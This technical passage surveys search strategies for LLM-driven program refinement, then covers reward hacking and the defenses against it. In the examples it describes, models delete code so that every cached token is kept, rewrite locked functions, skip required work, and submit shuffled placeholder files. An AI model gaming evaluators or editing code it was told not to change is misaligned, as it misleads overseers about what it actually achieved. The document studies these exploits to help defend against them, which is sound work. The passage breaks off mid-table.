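A pipeline that refines its programs can keep refining the best one or spread the effort across a tree or population. Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) compared these options in *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* on 22 Kaggle competitions, using DeepSeek-R1 and 24 hours on one GPU per run. They first kept AIDE's operators and changed only the selection rule. Greedy selection, tree search with three exploration settings, and evolutionary selection won medals at nearly the same rate.

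Toledo and colleagues then changed the operators, using prompts that asked for simple programs first and more complex ones later, and that showed the model only the most relevant earlier attempts. With greedy selection, the medal rate rose from 39.8% to 45.5%. Replacing greedy selection with MCTS raised it only to about 47%. The software that ran the agents made a larger difference. AIDE with OpenAI's o1-preview model won medals in 35.2% of attempts in an earlier evaluation by other researchers, and in 45.9% when Toledo and colleagues ran it in their own environment.

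These results don't rule out a benefit from tree search. The ranking of the methods changed during the 24 hours, and clear differences appeared only after hour 19. Hambardzumyan and colleagues point out that noisy validation scores may also have hidden real differences. This version of MCTS also averaged the scores in each branch instead of taking the best, which is a disadvantage in program search.

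*FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared six research agents using the same model (GPT-5.4), code editor and experiment runner. The agents tried to improve existing machine-learning code on 18 tasks in areas such as privacy, fairness and continual learning. Each agent had three runs per task, with 100 experiments per run. The score is the improvement on held-out data as a fraction of the metric's possible range.

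| Agent | Search method | Mean improvement |
|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist-v2 | Tree search that extends the most promising program | 0.193 |
| Autoresearch | Greedy hill-climber | 0.192 |
| AIDE | Tree search that improves the best program and repairs failed ones | 0.178 |
| OpenEvolve | Evolving population | 0.151 |
| The AI Scientist (first version) | Separate chains of ideas | 0.132 |
| AIRA | MCTS with UCT | 0.132 |

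The greedy climber nearly matched the best tree search and beat the other four agents. Its lead over OpenEvolve came entirely from two of the 18 tasks, one on privacy and one on continual learning. The ranking of the lower agents therefore depends heavily on the choice of tasks. To make the comparison fair, Zou and colleagues removed each agent's own code editor and supporting components, which may have hurt the more complex agents most.

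*Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (2026) goes further and proposes replacing archives and evolutionary frameworks with repeated edits to the best verified program. Oved and colleagues note that the paper measures compute in hours instead of tokens, so its results don't show which method performs better per token.

### When a broader search pays

Zou and colleagues explain their results by how often an edit improves the program. When many small edits raise the score, a greedy climber improves steadily without spending effort on weaker programs. When improvements are sparse, it gets stuck because it discards every change that doesn't help immediately. For example, suppose one change lowers a program's score from 0.70 to 0.65, and a second change then raises it to 0.80. The greedy climber rejects the first change, so it reaches 0.80 only if the model makes both changes at once. A tree search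 keeps the 0.65 program and can extend it later.

To test the idea, Zou and colleagues built an agent that climbs greedily until its score has stopped improving for a set number of steps, then develops several of its best programs in parallel. It reached a mean improvement of 0.208, against 0.193 for the best tree search. When they divided the tasks by how often edits had helped, the greedy climber ranked first where improvements were frequent and sixth where they were rare. The new agent ranked in the top two in both groups.

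The explanation is plausible, but this evidence for it is weak. The new agent's average lead over 18 tasks was 0.015, which a gain of 0.27 on a single task would produce. On the continual-learning task, the best tree search's three runs had a standard deviation of 0.34, so a few lucky runs could account for the whole lead. Zou and colleagues also divided the tasks after the runs, which makes it easier to find a split that fits the explanation. They did not include best-of-N, so their results compare broad search with greedy search and leave open whether either beats independent sampling.

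In the Heilbronn result, evolution gained most on a task where edits kept helping. This need not contradict the explanation, because the two comparisons have different baselines. Refinement should beat fresh draws where edits keep improving a good program, and a broad search should beat a greedy one after most edits have stopped helping.

A small pilot can estimate how often edits improve a program. If none of 30 edits to a decent program raises its score, the true success rate is probably below 10%, since a rate of 10% would produce 30 failures in a row only 4% of the time. The rate usually falls as the program improves, so it's worth repeating the pilot on a stronger program. A search that starts greedily and broadens when progress stops is a reasonable default.

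### A protocol for a fair test

1. Keep the model, task description, starting program, evaluator, time limits and execution software the same for every method. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) reports that simple methods keep up with specialized pipelines in several domains, and that some apparent gains come from domain knowledge in the set-up.
2. Choose the resource that will run out first and give each method the same amount of it. Count every call, including retries, summaries and programs that crash, and record the total spent when each program finishes.
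3. Run best-of-N, independent refinement and a greedy hill-climber alongside the full search. Also tune the constants of one good program, with as many evaluations as the search gets.
4. Run each method at least ten times if runs are affordable. Three runs per search on 40 problems let Xu and colleagues detect differences of about 61 points, which is nearly half of independent refinement's lead over best-of-N.
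5. Compare the methods at several budgets and for several numbers of runs. The reversal between one run and forty that Oved and colleagues found, mentioned earlier, occurred on data broadcast. EvoX scored 1.19 with one run, against 1.33 and 1.50 for the other two systems, and 1.82 with the best of 40, against 1.52 and 1.59.
6. Check the winning programs of every method for exploits, using the same test on each. Then score them on data that no method used during its search.

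Comparing several numbers of runs doesn't require new experiments. Sort the final scores of n runs from the worst, x₁, to the best, xₙ. The expected best score of k runs drawn at random from them is

E(k) = Σ x_i·C(i − 1, k − 1)/C(n, k), summed over i from k to n

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With five runs that scored 0.50, 0.55, 0.60, 0.70 and 0.90, the expected score of one run is 0.65, and the expected best of two is 0.745. The same formula gives the expected score of best-of-N from a large pool of independent programs. It becomes unreliable when k is close to n, because the result then depends almost entirely on the single best run.

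Testing five methods ten times each on one problem costs $200 to $300, at $4 to $6 per run. Running five methods three times each for 24 hours on a Kaggle task with AIRA2's hardware would take 2,880 GPU-hours, or about $8,600 at $3 per GPU-hour. A team that can afford only one baseline should choose independent refinement, since no search in Xu and colleagues' main comparison scored higher.

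## When programs exploit the evaluator

Reward hacking is more likely in a search than when a model writes a single answer, because a search tries many programs, keeps the highest-scoring ones and builds new programs from them.

### How one exploit takes over a search

Suppose one candidate in a thousand contains an exploit, whether the model intended it or not. In a search over 1,500 candidates, the chance of at least one exploit is 1 − 0.999¹⁵⁰⁰, or 78%. Best-of-N with 1,500 draws has the same chance, but the exploit stays in one program, whereas in a tree or population later programs inherit it.

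Under the 1/rank weighting described earlier, the top program in a population of ten is chosen as the parent 34% of the time. If that program is an exploit and two of its children also outrank every program without the exploit, the three together are chosen 63% of the time. With five such programs at the top, the share is 78%. Children usually keep the exploit, because the model copies most of the parent's code and a child without the exploit scores lower.

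An exploit can also spread to other branches, because crossover prompts often include the best programs so far and islands exchange their top-scoring programs. In Ishibashi and colleagues' island settings, each island copies its best programs to its neighbors every 50 programs.

An exploit's score can also be an outlier that distorts min-max rescaling, as described earlier. In Ishibashi and colleagues' circle-packing task, legitimate programs score at most about 2.636, but some exploits scored more than 10 billion. Rescaling with such an outlier would push every legitimate score almost to zero.

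### A cache rule that dropped nothing

*Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* describes CacheCraft, a project that used OpenEvolve to find the rules mentioned earlier for dropping part of a language model's cache. The evaluator applies a rule to drop most of the cache, then measures the model's performance on RULER, a benchmark of tasks with long prompts.

Each candidate scores every token and returns the positions of the k highest-scoring tokens, where k is the number that fits in the smaller cache. The original code called `argpartition` to rearrange all the positions so that the best k came last, then used the slice `[-k:]` to keep only those. For example, if five tokens score 0.1, 0.9, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.2 and k = 2, `argpartition` gives an order such as 0, 4, 2, 3, 1 (counting positions from 0), and the slice keeps 3 and 1.

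In two of four 500-iteration runs, the model deleted the five-character slice that limited which positions the function returned. The function then returned every position, the surrounding code kept them all, and the evaluator didn't check the length of the list. Both programs scored 95.6 on RULER, supposedly with 88% of the cache removed, against 95.7 for the full cache. The close match made the researchers suspicious, so they listed the tokens each program kept and saw that both kept all of them.

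When the researchers restored the slice, the scores fell to 68.2 and 27.0. Two existing hand-written rules scored 69.2 and 70.6 on the same test, and CacheCraft's own best rule scored 84.6. The 27.0 suggests that the exploit also stopped the search from favoring good ranking formulas, since a program that keeps every token scores 95.6 with any formula.

The same exploit returned in a longer run of 1,500 iterations, this time in code that the model was not supposed to change. The researchers had put marker comments around the scoring formula, the only part open to edits. At iteration 1,073, the best program scored 90.7 without the exploit, close to the published rule's 91.2. By iteration 1,264, a new best program scored 95.6, but the model had rewritten the locked function that picks the top tokens and had again left out the slice. The search did not keep the earlier, valid program, and the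 researchers had to go back to iteration 1,073 for a result they could report.

The markers had no effect on which edits OpenEvolve accepted. Its default prompt did not mention them, and the code that applies the model's edits did not check whether a change fell between them. Earlier in the same run, the model had cut a locked data structure from 22 fields to 5. The researchers added a length check after the first exploit but don't explain why it did not stop the second. The long run presumably used an evaluator without that check.

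The researchers caught both exploits because they knew the score with the full cache, and a rule that drops most of the cache should not match that score. Many open-ended tasks have no such upper limit to check scores against.

### Programs that leave out part of the task

Cheng and colleagues found several exploits in their computer-systems tasks, most of which skipped work. In the load-balancing task, a language model is made of many parts called experts, and the program decides how many copies of each to make and which GPUs should hold them. One candidate gave 97% of the experts zero weight, which left very little load to balance and produced a high score. Cheng and colleagues fixed this by requiring at least one copy of every expert.

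In the data-transfer task, some candidates cut the cost by 90% by leaving out part of the data they were supposed to send. In a task that assigns language models to GPUs, a candidate deleted the variable that held the memory limit. This caused an error, but the program caught it and continued without applying the limit. In a task to improve a team of cooperating language-model agents, some candidates bypassed one stage of the evaluation.

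The scheduling program mentioned earlier, which handled three of 300 transactions, exploited the same kind of gap. In these tasks the evaluator can count the pieces of data delivered or the transactions scheduled, and reject any program that leaves some out.

In mathematics, an exploitable evaluator often tests a condition at a limited number of points when the condition must hold everywhere. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* reports that AlphaEvolve exploited such evaluators, for example when the condition was positivity. Suppose a function has to stay positive between 0 and 1, and the evaluator tests it at 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on. The function cos(200πx) equals 1 at all of these points and −1 halfway between them. A finer grid can be exploited in the same way with a faster wave. A reliable evaluator has to bound the function over each whole interval, which takes longer.

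### A perfect score and a shuffled file

An exploit can also begin as an ordinary bug. Hambardzumyan and colleagues tested a version of AIRA2 in which the agents wrote their own validation code and reported their own scores. They saw bugs in such code that gave perfect validation scores however the program split the data. No later program can beat a perfect score, so the bug ended further progress. Scores normally vary slightly between splits, so a perfect score on every split is a warning sign.

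*Frontis-MA1* (2026) describes a language model trained to write and improve machine-learning programs, then used as the operator in an evolutionary search. The model exploited the evaluator during reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat outputs that earn a high reward. Each task came with a sample submission, a file of placeholder predictions that shows the required format. The model wrote programs that randomly shuffled this file and submitted it.

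When reward on difficult tasks quickly leveled off at a very low value, the researchers examined individual cases and found the exploit. A shuffled file scores badly, but it never crashes or runs out of time. Suppose a program that attempts the task gets a reward of 0.4 one time in ten and 0 otherwise, an average of 0.04. If the shuffled file gets 0.05 every time, training favors the shuffled file.

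During a search, the first program that solved the task legitimately would outscore an exploit this weak. But a model that learns the exploit in training will tend to repeat it in every search that uses the model.

### Checking what the program returns

Output checks are the most direct defense, and CacheCraft gives the clearest evidence for them. Its new check requires a program to output exactly k distinct positions, all within the prompt. A program that fails is invalid and gets no quality score. This rules out programs that keep every position, however the model came to write them.

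The researchers use a looser check for rules that keep tokens in blocks of 20, because such rules can't always keep exactly k tokens. The program must return at least one position, the positions must be unique and within the prompt, and every prompt in a batch must have the same number of them. As described, this check would accept a program that returned every position, so it also needs an upper limit, such as k plus one block.

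A format check does not stop the shuffled submission, because it has the right rows and columns and no missing values. It would help more for the evaluator to score the sample file once as a baseline and give no reward to a program that doesn't clearly beat it.

Some tasks have a provable upper bound on the score. If 26 circles fit into a unit square without overlapping, their total area is at most 1, so the sum of their squared radii is at most 1/π. The sum of the radii, which is the score, is therefore at most √(26/π), or about 2.88. Ishibashi and colleagues removed scores above 3 from the results of runs without their detector, and this cutoff cannot exclude a valid packing. A complete check is also easy. The evaluator only needs to test each circle against the four sides and each of the 325 pairs for overlap, but it must do so in code that the program can't change.

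These checks catch only the failures their designers thought of. Cheng and colleagues therefore recommend combining several measures, such as correctness, speed and robustness, and adding test cases meant to break programs.

### Small edits and locked code

Cheng and colleagues report that reward hacking was more frequent and harder to spot when the model could rewrite the whole file than when it returned only the changed lines, but they give no counts. The deleted memory limit and the missing data both came from whole-file rewrites. They recommend starting with small edits and allowing rewrites only when the search needs more varied programs. They also suggest first removing any code the search doesn't need from the file.

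Their explanation is that small edits can't reach code outside the editable region. But in CacheCraft's long run, the model used a small edit to remove the slice from the locked function, so the explanation is wrong for at least one version of OpenEvolve. Limiting the size of an edit limits accidental damage, but it doesn't prevent changes to locked code.

A pipeline can lock code by comparing it with the original after every edit, as ShinkaEvolve does after whole-file rewrites, and rejecting the candidate if anything outside the editable region has changed. It can also copy only the text between the markers into a clean version of the file, which discards changes anywhere else. CacheCraft proposes a patch of about ten lines that rejects edits outside the markers, and a sentence in the prompt warning that the pipeline will discard them. It reports no run with the full patch, so the patch's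 effect on the search is untested.

Comparing text can miss changes to locked code. In Python, code inside the editable region can replace a locked function while the program is running, so a different function runs even though the locked text still matches the original.

### Keeping the scoring out of the program's reach

When a candidate runs, Jin and colleagues' evaluator overwrites the validation data and the length of the validation sequences, as well as the training data and loss function. It also protects the masks that control which tokens the trained model can read. Without the mask that hides later tokens, the model could read the token it has to predict, and its loss would drop to almost zero without any real learning.

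Jin and colleagues don't report how many exploits this prevented. The method protects only the items on the list, so it works best when the list is short and complete. They suggest that a future evaluator could test whether a new loss function is equivalent to the standard one, which would allow legitimate changes that the current version overwrites.

A stricter approach is to run the scoring where the candidate program can't reach it. In AIRA2, Hambardzumyan and colleagues split the labeled data before the search starts. The agents train on 80%. The system uses another 10% to guide the search and the last 10% to select the final program, and it hides the labels for both from the agents. When an agent submits a program, the system runs and scores it in a separate container (an isolated software environment) and returns only the score.

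Removing this protocol from AIRA2 lowered the average percentile rank on the Kaggle tasks:

| Version | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate scoring with hidden labels | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| Agents report their own scores | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |

The gaps are large compared with their standard error of about 5 points. But the comparison changes several things at once, so the separate container's share of the gain is unknown. The version without the protocol also let each program choose its own validation split, which makes scores noisier. Hambardzumyan and colleagues think this noise caused most of the decline over time that earlier studies had blamed on overfitting.

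Separate scoring prevents a program from reading the answers or changing the evaluator. It would not have caught CacheCraft's first exploit, where the program returned an invalid answer and the evaluator accepted it, so a pipeline also needs to check that outputs are valid.

### A second model as inspector

In Vesper, the system of Ishibashi and colleagues, a second agent reads the code of each scored candidate and judges whether the program solves the problem or exploits the evaluation. Candidates that it flags as exploits can't become parents. This agent was always GPT-5.1-codex-mini, the cheaper of the two models that wrote programs.

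The table gives circle-packing results from two runs per setting. In some settings, the agents could read a database of earlier attempts. The results without the inspector exclude scores above 3.

| Model writing programs | Can read earlier attempts | Programs per run | Flagged as exploits | Best score with inspector | Best score without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-codex | Yes | 568 | 16.6% | 2.63110 | 2.63599 |
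| GPT-5.2-codex | No | 338 | 7.8% | 2.63599 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.1-codex-mini | Yes | 87 | 0% | 2.61232 | 2.63598 |
| GPT-5.1-codex-mini | No | 101 | 0% | 2.62721 | 2.63586 |

Ishibashi and colleagues write that the inspector improved results for the stronger model, but their table shows a tie in one setting and a lower score with the inspector in the other. The inspector also uses tokens, and with it the stronger model tested about a quarter fewer programs on the same budget.

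The searches without an inspector still found packings as good as the best in the table, although some of their programs scored above 10 billion. One possible reason is that they drew 30% of parents from the lower-ranked programs on each island, so a top-ranked exploit could not be chosen every time. The inspector's benefit here is that the search returns a valid program instead of an exploit. On this task, limiting the score to 3 worked nearly as well without extra computation.

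Ishibashi and colleagues don't report how often the inspector was wrong, but it flagged none of about 376 programs written by the cheaper model. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, that would happen only 2% of the time, so the rate on those programs was probably below 1%. The stronger model's programs may be harder to judge.

The inspector missed no impossible scores in the four runs with the stronger model, since the best score it let through was valid. It might have missed an exploit with a believable score, and the results would not show it.

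Missing an exploit usually harms a search more than rejecting a legitimate program. Suppose an inspector misses one exploit in ten and wrongly rejects one legitimate program in twenty. In a run of 338 programs, 26 of them exploits, it would reject about 16 legitimate programs and let two or three exploits through. Losing 16 candidates hardly matters, but a single missed exploit may become the top-ranked parent. A score ceiling or an output check is therefore useful even with an inspector.

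*Frontis-MA1* uses a judge in a setting where false alarms matter more. A language model, o3-mini, reads each program before it runs. If the judge finds reward hacking, the system doesn't run the program and gives it a reward of −0.5. In the example above, the shuffled file earned 0.05 and honest programs averaged 0.04. With this penalty, the judge would need to catch only about 2% of shuffled files to make honest work more rewarding. If it also wrongly flagged one honest program in ten, the average reward for honest work would drop to −0.014, below the 0 that a crash earns. The paper reports neither the judge's error rates nor a comparison of training with and without it.

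Programs can also exploit an inspector that is itself a language model. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* reports that the evaluators AlphaEvolve exploited included some that relied on answers from a cheap language model. Hiding the inspector's reasons from the main model gives it less information for getting around the inspector, but also prevents it from using those reasons to learn from an honest mistake.

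### Which models produce exploits

Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that more capable models exploit evaluators more often. Their evidence comes from two models on one task, with four runs of each under the inspector. The difference on that task is clear, with the more capable model exploiting the evaluator in 8–17% of its programs and the other model in none.

Weaker models also exploit evaluators. *Frontis-MA1* reports the shuffled files mainly in its smaller, early models, and CacheCraft's exploits came from a 35-billion-parameter model that ran on a local machine. Finding a subtle flaw in an evaluator takes more ability, but deleting a slice or shuffling a file takes no skill, and a weak model may produce such an exploit because its honest attempts fail. Switching to a weaker model therefore doesn't prevent exploits.

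In the Vesper results, the stronger model also produced exploits about twice as often when it could read earlier attempts, which may mean that agents copy exploits from one another. The database stores only programs that pass the inspector, so an exploit could spread this way only if the inspector had missed it. With two runs per setting, the difference may also be due to chance. Telling copying apart from chance would require tracing each exploit to the programs its agent had read, and Ishibashi and colleagues don't report doing this.

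The risk that an exploit spreads to other programs depends on what a system shares between attempts. Independent refinement shares nothing, so an exploit ends with the attempt that produced it. A plain tree search passes it only to descendants, while a system with crossover, islands or a readable database can spread it to any program. The more a pipeline shares, the more important it is to check candidates before they enter the archive instead of checking only the final winner.

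### Repairing a search after an exploit

Fixing the evaluator leaves the exploit's descendants in the archive with inflated scores. To correct them, the pipeline can apply the new check to every stored program, rescore the ones that pass if the scoring itself has changed, and recalculate the values in the tree. This works better than deleting every descendant, because some descendants may have lost the exploit or gained a useful change, and a program in another branch may have picked up the exploit from a crossover prompt.

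In CacheCraft's long run, about 12% of the 1,500 candidates, or 180 programs, reached the archive. A full evaluation takes 5 to 7.5 minutes, so rescoring them all one at a time would take 15 to 22 hours. Checking only the length of each program's output on a few prompts would be much faster, and would be enough to detect this exploit.

Written summaries of the search also need checking. A note that a program improved when it returned the full list of positions would lead the model back to the exploit.

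## Selecting on noise and overfitting the search data

Selection on noise and overfitting can both make a program score too high, even if it doesn't exploit the evaluator. In selection on noise, scores vary by chance and the search picks a program whose score happened to be high. In overfitting, repeated edits adapt the programs to quirks of the evaluator's data that other data don't share. Both cause a generalization gap, in which the winner scores lower on held-out data than it did during the search. Repeating measurements reduces noise, but detecting overfitting requires new data.

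### How much luck the winner had

Suppose a search tests 1,000 programs that are all equally good, and each score differs from the program's true quality by a random error with a standard deviation of 1 point. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the highest score is about 3.2 points too high on average, so the search appears to have found a better program when it hasn't. The excess grows slowly with the number of programs, from 1.5 points for 10 programs to 2.5 for 100 and 3.9 for 10,000.

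Suppose the user then scores the top ten programs on fresh data with the same error and keeps the best. The new errors are independent of the old ones, so the ten programs again have equal chances of scoring highest, and the highest score is still about 1.5 points too high on average. To get an unbiased estimate, the user has to score the chosen program alone on a third set of data. That score can still be wrong by a point or so, but it is as likely to be too low as too high.

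Real programs differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is real. If true quality has a standard deviation of τ across programs and the error has a standard deviation of σ, the best of 1,000 programs leads the average score by about

3.24·√(τ² + σ²)

and luck accounts for the fraction σ²/(τ² + σ²) of that lead. With σ = 1 and τ = 3, the lead is 10.2 points, of which 1.0 is luck. With τ = 1, it is 4.6 points and half of it is luck. With τ = 0.2, it is 3.3 points and almost all of it is luck. Noise therefore matters most late in a search, when the leading programs are nearly equal.

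### How a lucky score redirects a tree search

Luck also affects where a tree search goes next. Suppose a branch has 20 programs, each with a true quality of 50, and 19 of them score 50 while one scores 53 by luck. The average is 50.15, so the lucky score has little effect on a search that averages the scores in each branch, as Zou and colleagues describe for the agent AIRA. A search that backs up the best score passes 53 to every ancestor of the lucky program.

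Suppose one branch has a lucky best score of 53, its sibling has a best score of 52, and the lowest score so far is 47. Min-max rescaling turns the one-point lead into 0.17. With an exploration factor of 0.1, a sibling with ten visits gets a bonus of at most 0.08 in a run of 1,000 evaluations, so the search keeps choosing the lucky branch.

How long this lasts depends on the backup rule. In MCTS-AHD, a program with children takes the value of its best child, so the lucky program's score of 53 counts only until the search expands it. The best of six equally good children would score about 51.3. But the lucky program stays in the elite set used for crossover prompts, and is still likely to be the final answer. Wang and Zeng's partial backup, with γ = 0.5, at first raises the parent only to 51.5 and the grandparent to 50.75.

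Backing up the best score also favors branches that already hold many programs. If all the programs are equally good and their scores have an error of 1 point, the best score among 50 programs is about 2.2 points too high, and the best among five is about 1.2 points too high. The larger branch looks about a point better only because of its size, so the search visits it more.

One remedy that takes little compute is to run each new record-holder again and store the average of the two scores. Among equally good programs, the k-th one tested sets a new record with probability 1/k, so 1,000 programs produce only seven or eight records on average. A search that makes real progress sets more, but the reruns are usually still a small share of all runs. Rerunning helps only with errors that change from run to run, because a deterministic program that gets a lucky score will get the same score again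 on the same data.

### Why editing fits the data faster than luck does

If coin flips determine the correct answers to a test of 100 yes-or-no questions, no program has a true accuracy above 50%. But if a search draws 1,000 programs that guess independently, the best one will get about 66 right.

Suppose the search instead refines one program. Each edit changes the answer to a different question, and the search keeps the edit only if the score rises, which happens only when the new answer is right. After at most 100 edits, the program gets all 100 questions right, but it would still get 50% on new questions. Refinement has used a tenth of the evaluations and produced a gap of 50 points instead of 16, even though the search never saw the correct answers.

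Real edits are rarely this precise, because changing a program usually changes many outputs at once. But the example shows that overfitting is easy when the test is small and fixed, the score is exact and the search tries many edits. Feedback on each test case makes it easier still, because the model can see which cases to target. Rerunning the program on the same test won't reveal the overfitting, because it will get 100 right each time.

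### Choosing by the test score

Toledo and colleagues found that their Kaggle agents had often found a better program than the one they submitted. The agents normally submitted the program with the best validation score. The researchers compared this with an oracle, a hypothetical selector that picks the program with the best test score from the same search. The oracle raised the medal rate by 9 to 13 percentage points, compared with about eight points for their best combination of search rule and operators.

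The oracle picks the program with the highest test score, so it benefits partly from luck. It would win more medals than a real selector even if all the programs were equally good. The 9 to 13 points are therefore more than any real selector could gain, and they don't show how much of the gap comes from noise and how much from overfitting.

### AIRA2's hidden evaluation

Hambardzumyan and colleagues tried to separate the two faults with Hidden Consistent Evaluation, the AIRA2 scoring protocol from the previous section. Scores on one hidden 10% of the labeled data guide the search, and another hidden 10% is used only to choose the final program. The system splits the data randomly once and uses the same split for every program and run. The final result comes from Kaggle's own test data, which neither the agents nor the search can use.

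Hidden evaluation beat the version whose agents reported their own scores by 15.0 points of average percentile rank at 24 hours and 19.7 at 72 hours, although the paper's text gives 13.0 and 18.4.

| Measure | 24 hours, hidden evaluation | 24 hours, self-reported | 72 hours, hidden evaluation | 72 hours, self-reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that won any medal | 57.8% | 46.5% | 61.1% | 47.5% |
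| Runs that won gold | 32.2% | 30.7% | 36.7% | 32.7% |

The gold rates are much closer together than the overall medal rates, and they differ by less than their standard errors of about 5 points. This would fit a self-reporting system that often finds an excellent program but sometimes submits a bad one.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues attribute the decline that other studies found in long runs to noise, not overfitting. If the search had overfitted the 10% of the data that guided it, choosing the final program by its score on that 10% should have produced worse test results as the search went on. Instead, test results kept improving, and choosing by the unused 10% made almost no difference. The remaining gap to an oracle was about 4 percentile points at 24 hours and slightly less at 72.

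The evidence rules out severe overfitting in these runs, but not a moderate amount. If a search raises the score on its own data by eight points and true quality by five, test results still improve. The two 10% sets are also equally noisy, so choosing by the unused set could avoid some overfitting, but noise could cancel the gain. These searches were short. On the heaviest tasks, where one worker tests at most 20 programs a day, eight workers test at most 480 in three days. Each submission gives the agent only one number about the hidden data. Hambardzumyan and colleagues warn that overfitting may become a problem as agents get more compute.

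Ordinary noise doesn't fully explain the earlier decline either. In the formula above, a larger N raises the winner's expected true quality as well as its luck, so normally distributed errors slow progress without reversing it. A decline requires more extreme errors, such as occasional scores unrelated to quality. If a bug gives one program in 200 a top score, the chance that the search contains at least one such program is 39% after 100 programs and 99% after 1,000. The researchers saw bugs of this kind, as the previous section described, and count them as part of the noise. In their own comparison, the self-reported version mostly leveled off. Its percentile rank fell by half a point between 24 and 72 hours, far less than the standard error.

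### Programming contests scored on private tests

A different kind of task, from ALE-Bench, gives clearer signs of overfitting. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) collected records of 121 searches by four evolutionary frameworks, each lasting 100 iterations. For 30 pairings of a framework and an ALE-Bench problem, they followed each search from its starting program to the program with the best score on the public test cases, and re-scored those programs on the hidden private ones.

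| Framework | Pairings | Private score rose | Fell by up to 200 points | Fell by more than 200 | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvolve | 9 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| ShinkaEvolve | 6 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| GEPA | 7 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| EvoX | 8 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 5 |

In nine of the 30 pairings, the public score rose while the private score fell. Pelleriti and colleagues write that two of the four frameworks overfit on at least 30% of their problems, but by their own counts three did: EvoX on three of eight, OpenEvolve on three of nine and ShinkaEvolve on two of six.

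Six of the nine falls were small, from 1 to 69 rating points, on a benchmark where the searches that Xu and colleagues compared averaged about 1,400 to 1,900. Falls of 1 or 3 points are hardly evidence of anything. The other three were 489, 1,610 and 1,995 points. Selection on noise is unlikely to have caused the two largest, because choosing among programs of similar quality leaves the result about as good as the starting program. A program that loses more than 1,600 points must do much worse on the private cases, perhaps because it relies on features of the public ones or runs out of time on new inputs. Pelleriti and colleagues don't report the cause.

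On one contest, OpenEvolve's private score rose by 1,606 points and ShinkaEvolve's fell by 1,610. On another, three of the four frameworks lost points. Pelleriti and colleagues conclude that the problem predicts overfitting better than the framework does. That is plausible, but with only one result for each framework on each problem, the differences between frameworks could also come from variation between runs.

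### Seven days of recordings against one

In the gravitational-wave search, the programs' scores on the seven days of search recordings had a correlation of 0.84 with their scores on a separate, later recording. Wang and Zeng take this as a sign of strong generalization.

This figure covers every program, and the scores ranged from below 1,000 to above 5,000. Telling a very good program from a very bad one is easy, so a wide range produces a high correlation. Choosing the final program means comparing a few that score almost the same. If the scatter around the trend is the same everywhere, and the leading programs are only a quarter as spread out as the whole set, the correlation among them would be

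(0.84 × 0.25)/√(0.84² × 0.25² + 1 − 0.84²) = 0.36

A correlation of 0.84 over all programs is good evidence that the search moved in the right direction, but much weaker evidence that the program ranked first is better than the one ranked fifth.

The separate recording is also a weak test because it is a single continuous stretch of 1.18 days. One false alarm in it amounts to about 25 a month, so it cannot measure lower rates, which make up about a third of the logarithmic range over which the evaluator scores programs. Wang and Zeng also used this recording to justify the 0.2-second timing limit, so it is no longer unused data, though choosing among six values probably biased the result very little.

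### Which fault to expect

Some tasks avoid both selection on noise and overfitting. Packing 26 circles into a square, for example, is a single fixed problem, and a correct evaluator measures exactly what the user wants, so the program doesn't need to generalize. Held-out data matters when a program has to work on inputs that the search did not include.

Noise is probably a bigger problem than overfitting when evaluations are slow, the validation set is small and programs train models from random starting points. Most Kaggle searches are like this. They test a few hundred programs, too few to overfit much through repeated edits, but the differences between the leading programs' scores may be smaller than the error in those scores. Overfitting becomes more likely when programs are deterministic, evaluations take seconds, and the model gets detailed results on the same few cases thousands of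 times.

A user can tell the faults apart by running the winner twice, first on the search data and then on new data.

| Result | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Score falls when the program runs again on the same data | Noise between runs |
| Score repeats, but falls on new data by no more than luck allows | Lucky choice of test cases |
| Score repeats, but falls on new data by more than luck allows | Overfitting or an exploit |

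For the second and third rows, the expected effect of choosing the best of N programs is at most

σ·√(2 ln N)

where σ is the standard error of one score. This holds even if the programs resemble one another, as long as their errors are roughly normal and the search did not use earlier scores to write later programs. For a program with 80% accuracy on 500 test cases, σ is 1.8 percentage points, and the limit for 1,000 programs is 6.7 points. A fall from 86% to 80% could therefore be luck, but a fall from 95% to 80% almost certainly is not.

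### Splitting the data

A search that has to generalize needs three separate datasets besides any data that programs train on: a search set to guide the search, a selection set for choosing among finalists, and a report set for computing the published score. AIRA2 splits its data this way, with the Kaggle test data as the report set.

The search should score every program on the same data split, because changing the split between programs adds random variation to their scores. If there is little data, the search can use several fixed folds and score each program on every fold after training it on the others. The split should also match how people will use the program. Forecasting data should be split by date, with the latest data in the report set, and all records from one patient or customer should be in the same set.

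When a simulator or random generator supplies the test cases, new ones are easy to produce. The search can then periodically switch to new cases and re-score its leading programs on them, which prevents it from overfitting one batch. The cases also need variety. In one task from Cheng and colleagues, a program decides when to use cheap cloud computers that may become unavailable at any moment, and searching on a single pattern of availability made the results worse.

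For that task, Cheng and colleagues ran the search on only 30% of the recorded availability patterns to limit overfitting, then reported results on the full set. Because the full set includes the search data, the reported average keeps 30% of any advantage the programs have on that data. Reporting results only on the other 70% would remove this advantage.

The agents must also have no access to the held-out data. On one question-answering task outside Kaggle, an AIRA2 agent downloaded the public data set, built a table of the test answers and scored a perfect 1.0. A language model's training data may include published solutions to a past competition, and no split of the competition data can correct for that. Data created after the model's training ended is safer.

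Holding back data leaves programs that train models with less training data. AIRA2 holds back 20% of the labeled data and doesn't retrain the winning program on the full set before the final test. Users who need the best possible program can retrain after selection, and should report the score from before retraining unless the report set is still unused.

### Choosing the final program

When candidates are close, scoring about ten finalists several times each on the selection set is better than picking the one with the highest search score. The table shows the average result of keeping the finalist with the best average score, assuming that the finalists' true quality has a standard deviation of 0.5 points and a single score has an error of 1 point.

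| Scores per finalist | Extra evaluations | True gain over the average finalist | Winner's score is too high by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.34 | 1.38 |
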